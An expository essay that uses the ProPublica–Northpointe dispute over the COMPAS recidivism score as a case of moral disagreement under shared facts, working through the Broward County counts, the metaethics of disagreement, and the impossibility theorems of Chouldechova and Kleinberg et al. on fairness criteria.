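# The COMPAS fairness dispute as a case of moral disagreement under shared facts

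## What did ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime after an arrest or a conviction. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, responded in July that COMPAS was equally fair to Black and white defendants, and ProPublica replied the same month that it stood by its conclusions. Both sides used the same records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, but they disagreed about which statistical comparison shows whether a risk score is fair.

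The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits the dispute with starting the academic literature on the fairness of predictive algorithms. It is also an unusually clear example for moral philosophy, because ProPublica and Northpointe could accept nearly all of the same figures and still reach opposite conclusions.

### The score and the records

Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that began the dispute, the company derives its scores from 137 questions that are either answered by defendants or filled in from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of them is about race, but Brennan told the reporters that it is hard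 to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

The Broward County sheriff's office decided in 2008 that, instead of building another jail, it would use COMPAS scores to help identify defendants whom a judge could safely release before trial. Each defendant received a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and separate scores for the risk of violence and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

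ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methodological paper that accompanied the article, explains how the reporters tested the scores. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth against about 80,000 criminal records running to April 1, 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period the score was meant to predict according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They had two full years of data for 7,214 people.

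ProPublica's reporters counted an arrest as an offence, so a person who committed another crime but was not arrested was recorded as not having reoffended. They also grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk", which makes any score of 5 or more a flag. Later work, including *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), re-examined the dataset, but in 2016 both parties argued from the counts ProPublica had compiled.

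### One table of counts

The table gives those counts and the resulting rates for Black and white defendants, who together make up 6,150 of the 7,214.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new offence, flagged as high risk | 805 | 349 |
| New offence, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New offence, flagged as high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
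| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

(The Black false positive rate is 44.85% to two decimal places, which ProPublica's article rounded up.)

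The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here a recorded new offence within two years. It describes the defendants and the police records, and does not depend on COMPAS.

The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. Brisha Borden, whose story opens ProPublica's article, was a false positive. She was 18 and Black when she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. She scored 8 but had no new charges two years later. The *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk. ProPublica's example was Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with a conviction for armed robbery, who scored 3 after shoplifting and later went to prison for a large theft.

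The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. Both this measure and the false positive rate depend on the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants who were flagged but did not reoffend. The false positive rate divides these numbers by all defendants of the same race who did not reoffend, which gives 45% for Black defendants, nearly twice the white rate. The positive predictive value is based on all flagged defendants instead. Of those, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so by this measure white defendants are at a disadvantage.

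Even people who know the case well have confused the two denominators. ProPublica's article printed its false positive rates under the heading "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which fits either reading. In its July reply, ProPublica gave the right counts but wrongly described the 45% as a share of the Black defendants with higher scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, and under that definition ProPublica's central finding would disappear.

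These rates define two standards of fairness. *Predictive parity* holds when the positive predictive value is equal across groups, so a judge can draw the same conclusion from a flag whatever the defendant's race. *Error-rate parity*, also called equalized odds, holds when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each equal across groups. People who will not reoffend are then equally likely to be flagged whatever their race, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to be missed.

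*Calibration* is the counterpart of predictive parity for a graded score. It holds when, at every score from 1 to 10, the same share of each group reoffends. A stricter form also requires that share to equal the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. This form applies only to scores that are probabilities, and a COMPAS score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance. Calibration can hold without predictive parity because a flag treats scores of 5 and 10 alike. If the flagged members of one group cluster near 10 and those of the other near 5, a larger share of those flagged in the first group will reoffend, even though people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

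On the counts above, COMPAS came close to predictive parity but was far from error-rate parity. The gap in positive predictive value is just under four percentage points, or about two standard errors, which is borderline statistically significant. The gap in false positive rates is over 21 points, or nearly thirteen standard errors. Retuning could not have closed both gaps, because an imperfect predictor cannot in general meet both standards when the base rates differ.

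### The charge, the reply and the answer

On May 23, 2016, ProPublica published an article by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. Its main charge was based on error rates. They reported that the tool made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate "but in very different ways." It wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly cleared white defendants more often. They treated this disparity as plainly unfair, and did not use the phrase "error-rate parity" or argue for it as a general principle.

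ProPublica's second criticism came from a regression, a statistical method for isolating the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a score above low, after adjusting for prior crimes, age, gender and whether the person later reoffended. Like the comparison of error rates, this one tests whether people with the same later outcome had received different scores.

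Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis in a letter before publication. Its full reply, the 37-page *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, defended the two standards named in the title. The company, which now trades as Equivant, summarises the paper in its *Response to ProPublica*, saying that technical mistakes, including misspecified regressions and the misuse of model errors, had led the reporters to a "false conclusion of racial bias".

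Northpointe used the term *accuracy equity* for a score that sorts people about equally well in each group. A common measure of sorting takes pairs of defendants and counts how often the one who reoffends has the higher score. ProPublica's own figures on a measure of this type supported Northpointe on this point, at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* objected that the company had smoothed the curves it used to show equal accuracy, and so had hidden differences between the groups. But even perfect accuracy equity would not answer the complaint about false positives, because it concerns only how well the score ranks defendants within each group. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score (and letting the scale run to 12) would not change the ranking within either group, but many more Black defendants would reach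 the cutoff of 5.

Predictive parity was the more direct answer, because it compares the groups at the cutoff. According to ProPublica, Northpointe argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. The company added that error rates were of no practical use to someone working in a criminal justice agency. This remark has a point. A judge at a bail hearing knows a person's score but not whether that person will reoffend, so she needs to know how likely people with that score are to reoffend. The false positive rate covers only people who did not reoffend, and she cannot identify them at the hearing.

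Northpointe's published defense of COMPAS relied on accuracy equity and predictive parity, although its standard is often said to have been calibration. Mostly others checked calibration, meaning whether each score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a Black and a white person with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, and classifies this as predictive parity. That is approximately true of the Broward data, in which ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended at somewhat higher rates in every risk category.

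ProPublica then published two replies, one for general readers and one for statisticians, both listed in its *July 2016 Archive* (2016). The general reply conceded that about 60% of the people with higher scores had gone on to commit new crimes, and that the rate was the same for Black and white defendants. It also agreed that more Black defendants should be expected to receive higher scores, because as a group they were more likely to be arrested again. But it said this was "not the whole story". ProPublica argued that the tool did what it should from the perspective of judges, its main customers, but not from that of defendants, especially those wrongly classified as future criminals. The tool flagged 59% of Black defendants, while 51% of Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a calibrated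 system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica answered that the disparity became starker when only scores of 8 and above were counted. The published figures support both claims. With the higher threshold, the false positive rates fall to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio rises from about two to about three.

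On another point ProPublica went wrong. It had calculated likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag should raise one's estimate that a person will reoffend, and had found a lower ratio for Black defendants (1.61) than for white defendants (2.23). It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the reverse, 59% against 63%. The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that one starts from, and the starting odds differed:

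- For Black defendants, 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06; times 1.61 gives 1.70, which is a probability of 63%.
- For white defendants, 966 to 1,488, or 0.65; times 2.23 gives 1.45, which is a probability of 59%.

So a flag was more informative about white defendants, yet flagged white defendants were slightly less likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. The mistake does not affect the error rates, on which ProPublica's main charge depended, but it shows why Northpointe's statisticians felt entitled to accuse the reporters of neglecting base rates.

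### Moral disagreement under shared facts

Technical disputes aside, Northpointe could accept that COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, and explain why that was to be expected. ProPublica could accept that a flag was about equally reliable for both races. They still disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and both took "biased" to imply injustice, not just a difference between two percentages. On its face, then, this is a case of *disagreement under shared facts*, a moral disagreement that remains when the parties agree on every relevant non-moral fact.

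Moral disagreements under shared facts are less common than they seem, because many disputes that sound moral rest on factual disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who differ over the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. More evidence could in principle bring them together. If two people agree about the effects and still differ over the penalty, it is much less clear what would settle the dispute, or whether there is anything to settle.

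The question of what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about belongs to metaethics, which asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or practises. On their view, ProPublica and Northpointe hold incompatible beliefs about one subject, and at least one of them is wrong. Non-cognitivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs, and would describe the dispute as a clash of attitudes, such as a demand that courts stop using the score and a wish that they continue. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a speaker or community, so they have to explain why two people with different standards contradict each other rather than just describe their own standards.

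The disagreements that most trouble moral realists are those that would persist under ideal conditions, where everyone has enough evidence and reasons carefully and without bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement calls these "radical". Agreeing on the facts isn't enough to make a dispute radical, since people can share every fact and still reason badly or see only what suits them. A dispute counts as radical only if the usual ways of explaining it away fail, and four of those matter here.

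The most obvious explanation for an apparent moral disagreement is that someone has the facts wrong. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, David Enoch (2008) imagines two people who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about which of two switches would do so. They have no real moral disagreement. Enoch, a realist, accepts that many disputes are like this but thinks it overwhelmingly unlikely that all are. For example, nobody expects a Nazi to change his mind after learning about the physiology of pain. In the COMPAS case, the obvious candidate for a hidden factual dispute is the gap between arrests and crimes.

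Enoch relies most on self-interest to explain moral disagreement. He observes that people's views on contested moral questions tend to match their interests, and that it would be astonishing if the American South had opposed slavery while the North defended it. Self-interest also explains why there is less disagreement in mathematics, where people usually have little to lose. Northpointe sold the tool under attack, so it had an obvious interest in defending it. ProPublica had a connection too, and disclosed in its article that one of its funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed another risk assessment tool. Such interests are a reason to re-examine a party's argument, but they don't show that the argument is bad.

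Another possibility is that ProPublica and Northpointe meant different things by "fair". If Northpointe meant equal reliability and ProPublica meant equal error rates, both said something true. Similarly, if people in one society call polygamy acceptable and people in another call it unacceptable, they don't contradict each other if each group is tacitly talking about its own society.

Northpointe attributed the disagreement to faulty reasoning by ProPublica. In its paper, Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring the base rate, which it called "an error in judgment about the probability of an event". Enoch lists discounting prior probabilities among the ordinary cognitive shortcomings behind moral mistakes. If the charge were right, ProPublica's reporters would have no reason to keep their verdict once they saw the error. They denied making it, saying that their regression had allowed for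 different rates of reoffending.

If all four explanations fail, the remaining disagreement appears to be about values, and opponents of moral realism have long wanted to use such disagreements as evidence against it. J. L. Mackie, who held that there are no moral facts, gave the best-known version of this argument in 1977. Moral codes vary widely between societies and between groups within a society. Mackie thought different ways of life explained this variation more plausibly than perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He did not draw a similar conclusion about science, because he attributed scientific disagreement to inadequate evidence.

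The argument from persistent disagreement to the denial of realism needs a further premise about knowledge, because people's ways of life could shape their moral views even if there were moral facts that some of them had missed. David Wiggins supplied a candidate, that if something is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. If he is right, a dispute that survived every improvement in the parties' evidence and reasoning would count directly against realism about its subject. A realist could reject the premise and hold that moral truths may lie beyond our reach, but most realists are unwilling to accept that, and a moral truth nobody can discover would be little help to a judge deciding on bail.

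Realists usually contest the supposed cases instead. Enoch recommends arguing that there is less moral disagreement than there seems, that interest and poor reasoning explain most of the rest, and that whatever is left over needs no special explanation. Some realists add that a few moral questions have no determinate answer. Enoch doubts that this helps much, because if it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible, people who are sure that it is and people who are sure that it isn't are both mistaken. By that reasoning, if the question about COMPAS had no determinate answer, ProPublica and Northpointe would both have been wrong to be so definite.

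Disagreement can also be used more modestly, to challenge claims to moral knowledge while leaving open whether moral truths exist. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that your belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Her principle doesn't require ideal conditions, only opponents who are about equally well placed to judge, so it applies to the Broward dispute. Suppose that a statistician at Northpointe and a data reporter at ProPublica had the same counts and were equally competent to read them. Unless one of them could point to something the other had got wrong, neither would know whether COMPAS was fair.

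## Why can the two standards not both be met?

Within a year of ProPublica's article, researchers had proved that when two racial groups have different base rates, no tool can produce flags that are equally reliable for both and errors that fall equally on both, unless its predictions are almost free of error. Building a tool that met both standards was therefore not a realistic way to end the dispute. The proofs require little more than school algebra. They apply to every way of making predictions, so a judge who made predictions without software would face the same conflict.

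### One equation for every table

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that connects the base rate, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The equation follows from the four cells of the table in three steps. The derivation starts with a group of N people whose base rate is p.

1. Np people reoffend, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses. That makes Np × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
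2. The PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. If the PPV is 60%, there are 40 mistaken flags for every 60 correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of mistaken flags. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

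The equation holds for any table in which the tool flags at least one reoffender and at least one person does not reoffend. In Broward County, it gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants.

Suppose a tool has the same PPV and the same false negative rate in both groups. The last two factors are then equal, so if the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), differ between the groups, the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for 1,000 people in each group, using Broward County's base rates, a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%.

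| | Base rate 51.4% | Base rate 39.4% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 514 | 394 |
| People who do not reoffend | 486 | 606 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 308 | 236 |
| Mistaken flags (40 for every 60 correct) | 206 | 158 |
| False positive rate | 206 of 486 = 42% | 158 of 606 = 26% |

The first group's false positive rate is higher for two reasons. The group has more reoffenders, so the tool issues more correct flags, and more mistaken ones too if the same share of flags is mistaken in both groups. The group also has fewer non-reoffenders, so the mistaken flags fall on a larger share of them.

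The same equation can be rearranged to give the odds that a flagged person reoffends:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which ProPublica misinterpreted. Under error-rate parity, the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so a flag is equally strong evidence in each. But if the groups' base rates differ, equally strong evidence leads to different conclusions. Predictive parity requires the conclusions to be equal, so a flag has to be weaker evidence for the group with the higher base rate. COMPAS fits this pattern, since its likelihood ratio was lower for Black defendants.

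The equation does not show that a gap as large as Broward County's was unavoidable. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85. Base rates therefore explain much of the disparity, but part of it came from how COMPAS divided its errors between false positives and false negatives in each group.

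A designer can choose which rate remains unequal. Chouldechova lists three options, each of which equalises two of the rates and lets the third differ. The next table shows what the Black rates would have to be, according to her equation, if the white rates stayed at their Broward values.

| | Black FPR | Black FNR | Black PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 44.9% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Equal PPV and FPR | 23.5% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
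| Equal PPV and FNR | 38.3% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Equal FPR and FNR | 23.5% | 47.7% | 70.2% |
| White rates, for comparison | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

The first option would leave more than two-thirds of Black reoffenders unflagged, which Chouldechova calls a substantial loss of accuracy. She adds that the first two options may reduce the disparity among non-reoffenders while increasing it among reoffenders, or the reverse. She thinks it may be better, in at least some cases, to give up predictive parity. One way to do that is to set a different cutoff for each group, but race then openly becomes a reason for flagging one person and not another. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, notes legal and moral pressure against this.

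Under the equation, a tool can also meet both standards when base rates differ if it never flags anyone by mistake and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. Its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, though it need not be a perfect predictor. No tool that predicts crime comes close to eliminating mistaken flags, and about two in five of the COMPAS flags in Broward County were mistaken.

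### The theorem for graded scores

COMPAS scores become flags only when someone chooses a cutoff. One might hope that the conflict comes from the cutoff and disappears when judges work with the full scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that it does not. Their theorem is about scores that are probabilities, and it has three conditions:

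- *Calibration within groups.* In each group, the share of people at each score who reoffend equals the score.
- *Balance for the negative class.* People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Each condition has an obvious appeal. Without calibration, a judge who saw two people with the same score would have a reason to treat them differently by race. Without balance for the negative class, people in one group who do not reoffend get higher scores on average than people in the other group who do not reoffend. For a graded score, the two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. Raghavan explains that one can apply the theorem to COMPAS by replacing each score with the share of defendants at that score who reoffended.

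The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof adds up a group's scores in two ways.

If scores are calibrated and ten people have a score of 0.7, seven of them reoffend, and their scores also add up to 7. The same holds at every other score, so the whole group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders, Np.

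The total is also the sum of what non-reoffenders and reoffenders receive. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Then the total is N(1 − p)x + Npy. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Like Chouldechova's equation, this one multiplies by the odds of reoffending, so if two groups have different base rates, at least one other term must also differ between them. Calibration fixes the total of the scores in each group, so the further reoffenders' average score falls below 1, the higher non-reoffenders' average must be. If reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders average 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 51.4% and 0.26 in a group with a base rate of 39.4%.

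The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups, so one pair of values has to satisfy both groups' equations. Each equation is a straight line on a graph. If the base rates differ, the two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction, with every non-reoffender scoring 0 and every reoffender scoring 1. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the equations don't conflict.

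Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three fairness conditions but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone the same score, the shared base rate, though this score would not help a judge tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. A more informative score could be calibrated for two groups with the same base rate and still separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders better in one group than in the other. The average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders would then differ between the groups.

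Neither exception applied in Broward County. The base rates differed by twelve percentage points, and according to Raghavan, Northpointe's own analysis put the tool's accuracy at about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Loosening calibration may not help much either, because the proof uses calibration only to establish that a group's average score equals its base rate. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents the theorem with that weaker requirement in place of calibration, and the conflict remains. A score with large errors for low-risk and high-risk people could meet the weaker requirement if the errors cancelled out, but it still could not meet both balance conditions.

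Chouldechova's result uses predictive parity, which concerns only people who are flagged, while the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues uses calibration, which concerns people at every score, including the lowest. Suppose a tool never flags anyone by mistake and catches half the reoffenders in each group. It satisfies predictive parity with equal error rates, but it isn't calibrated, because unflagged people are more likely to reoffend in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova's equation, though, shows how large the inequality in error rates must be at a particular cutoff. COMPAS falls under both results, because judges could see the scores as well as the labels low, medium and high.

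### How close is close enough?

Both proofs concern exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. ProPublica did not object to a gap of one percentage point, and Northpointe claimed predictive parity despite a gap of almost four. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But their general statement does not determine whether base rates twelve points apart count as nearly equal.

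In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how many more options a small tolerance allows. They used a computer to list the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that satisfy the equation for two groups, in steps of one percentage point, and counted those in which the groups differed by no more than the tolerance on each rate. With a tolerance of zero, they found combinations only where the base rates were equal, as the proofs require. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were available as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%, and Broward County's base rates meet both conditions.

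In Broward County, if the white error rates stayed the same and the tolerance were five points, the tool would have to make both kinds of error more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The Black false positive rate would have to be at least 28% and the Black false negative rate at least 52%, compared with white rates of 23.5% and 47.7%. Otherwise, the tool's flags would be more reliable for Black defendants, with a PPV more than five points higher than for white defendants.

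A tolerance of ten points allows a more sensible compromise. If a higher cutoff for Black defendants had lowered their false positive rate to 32% and raised their false negative rate to 40%, their PPV would have been 66.5%. All three figures would be within seven to nine points of those for white defendants. The impossibility results therefore do not justify a 21-point gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS was accurate enough to reach those rates, Northpointe could have made that gap much smaller by accepting a somewhat larger gap in PPV.

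Bell and colleagues also looked for near-fair predictions in 16 tasks drawn from five real datasets. The data covered Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and an American census survey, but not crime. For each task, they tested whether they could select a given share of people while keeping all three rates close across groups, with no loss of PPV. In the Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils were 40% and 28%, this was possible for selections of between 5% and 90% of the pupils. In the German exam, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, no selection worked. None worked for boys and girls in the Ukrainian-language exam either, although their base rates were close, at 11% and 4%.

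The program that chose the selections in these experiments had access to the outcomes, so it could pick exactly the mixture of correct and mistaken choices that balanced the rates. Bell and colleagues point out that some model could in principle make any such selection, if only by storing a list of the people to select. But a tool for use in court has to work from what is known before the outcome, and the experiments do not show that such a tool could find the same balance.

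Other methods deliberately give up part of each standard. Zehlike and colleagues built a procedure that adjusts scores after a tool has produced them. It starts from three versions of the scores, each meeting one of the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, and moves continuously between them according to weights that the user sets. It meets a condition completely only if the user gives that condition all the weight. They tested the procedure on the COMPAS data, among others, and defend it partly on the legal ground that courts often have to balance conflicting rights rather than enforce one in full.

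As Zehlike and colleagues report, Pleiss and colleagues found that exact calibration is compatible with a relaxed form of equality for only one kind of error at a time. Even that requires, in effect, replacing some of the predictions with random ones. Raghavan summarizes the result as making predictions worse for one group without improving them for anyone.

### A calibrated score with equal errors

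Another approach satisfies both calibration and equal error rates exactly. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) first prove that no single output of an uncertain predictor can meet both demands when base rates differ. They then note that a system like COMPAS has two outputs, a score and a decision based on that score. They propose requiring calibration for the score and equal error rates for the decision.

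Suppose a tool has the same error rates for both groups, the 23.5% and 47.7% that COMPAS had for white defendants. Among flagged people, 70% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants then reoffend. Among unflagged people, 40% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants do. If each person's score is the reoffending rate for their race and flag status, a flagged Black defendant scores 0.70 and an unflagged white defendant scores 0.29. These scores are calibrated, because 70% of people with a score of 0.70 reoffend, and the same holds for the other three scores. A judge who detains everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, whatever their race, detains exactly the flagged defendants, so the error rates are equal across the two groups.

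The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, because the average scores are not balanced. In this example, defendants who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.47 if they are Black and 0.36 if they are white. The difference does no harm only because the judge checks just whether each score is above or below 0.5.

Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a tool can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates across groups. In each group, the likelihood of reoffending must be at or above the chosen cutoff for flagged people and below it for unflagged people. Whether a tool can meet these requirements and also equalise its error rates depends on how informative its data are, so having more information about defendants makes this easier. They applied their method to COMPAS and found that it could remove the disparity in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

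Their solution has three drawbacks, two of which they acknowledge. First, the decisions are usually less accurate than the best ones the data would allow. Second, the flags are not equally reliable (70% against 59% in the example), so Northpointe could reply that the method keeps calibration but gives up predictive parity, which the company had asked for. Third, Raghavan notes that the method needs a decision-maker who simply applies the cutoff, which the law may not allow. A judge who gave more weight to a score of 0.70 than to one of 0.59 would bring the inequality back.

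The tool could also leave some cases to a person and score only a subset of defendants in which both groups have the same base rate. It could then meet every condition for that subset. But Raghavan points out that the theorem applies to the whole process, including the cases the person decides.

### Comparing similar people

The remaining approach changes both standards so that they no longer conflict. Both compare all Black defendants with all white defendants, although the two groups may differ in age, criminal record and much else. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Beigang revises error-rate parity and predictive parity using matching, a technique from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations. Matching compares members of one group only with members of the other who resemble them in relevant respects. Beigang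 argues that the revised standards are compatible. He also addresses the problem in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), an article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

The exception for equal base rates suggests why such a revision might work. If each Black defendant is matched with a white defendant who has the same relevant features, and those features account for the difference in reoffending, the matched groups have the same base rate. The equation then no longer requires their error rates to differ.

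Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, argues that fairness standards based only on observed statistics are limited in principle. Two different causal histories can produce the same statistics and still call for different judgements about fairness. For example, a group's false positive rate can be the same whether its higher scores reflect its members' conduct or a history of closer policing.

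The difficulty with matching is deciding which characteristics are relevant. If defendants are matched by number of previous arrests, the comparison leaves out any disparity that arises because Black defendants have more previous arrests. This is appropriate if arrests are a fair basis for treating people differently, but otherwise it hides the problem. ProPublica and Northpointe could both accept the revised standards and still disagree about what to match on. Matching also changes the complaint, because ProPublica was concerned about Black defendants as a group, including those with no close white counterpart in the data.

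*Counterfactual fairness*, a causal standard, requires roughly that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to the other group. Beigang's *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that in some realistic circumstances, any algorithm that meets this standard violates both error-rate parity and predictive parity.

### What the proofs leave open

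Nobody has overturned the original results, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly studied related questions. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (2025), Defrance and De Bie set out to find the largest sets of common standards that a yes-or-no predictor can meet at once. The earlier theorems had only ruled combinations out, so this work gives designers a list of standards they can meet together.

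*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies inequalities that can arise without a conflict between standards. For example, if outcomes in one group are inherently harder to predict, a tool can equalise the groups' error only by making its overall error at least as high as the lowest achievable in that group. So even a society that chose a single standard of fairness might have to accept less accurate predictions to meet it. In Broward County, the disparity was mostly in the kind of error COMPAS made, not in its overall error rate, which was 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants.

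Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend that designers keep the conflicting measures and set an acceptable range for each instead of looking for one correct standard, because dropping a measure ignores the concerns of the people who care about it. Their advice fits the finding that approximate fairness is often possible. But somebody still has to set the ranges, and arithmetic cannot show which ranges are acceptable. In Broward County, a tolerance of five percentage points in the false positive rate amounts to about 90 Black defendants who were flagged and did not reoffend.

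How much an inequality matters also depends on what a flag is used for. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag in Broward County had meant 30 days in jail and no flag had meant release, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not. If a flag had instead brought help with housing or treatment, a larger share of Black than white non-reoffenders would have received that help. Raghavan describes several proposals to use risk scores in this way. The theorem still applies to these proposals, but violating one of its conditions may be less objectionable when a flag brings help.

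These results do not determine which standard fairness requires. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova described fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. In 2024, Raghavan wrote that the theorem explains the COMPAS dispute but does not necessarily resolve it, and that no consensus had emerged on which measure should take priority.

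The proofs are compatible with at least three moral conclusions. Someone who thinks fairness requires meeting both standards can conclude that every imperfect risk score is unfair to someone when base rates differ. Someone who thinks it must always be possible to act fairly can conclude that at least one of the standards is not a requirement of fairness, a possibility Hedden discusses in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Someone who regards each standard as one consideration among several can try to balance them. Choosing among these conclusions requires a further premise about what fairness is or whether it can always be achieved.

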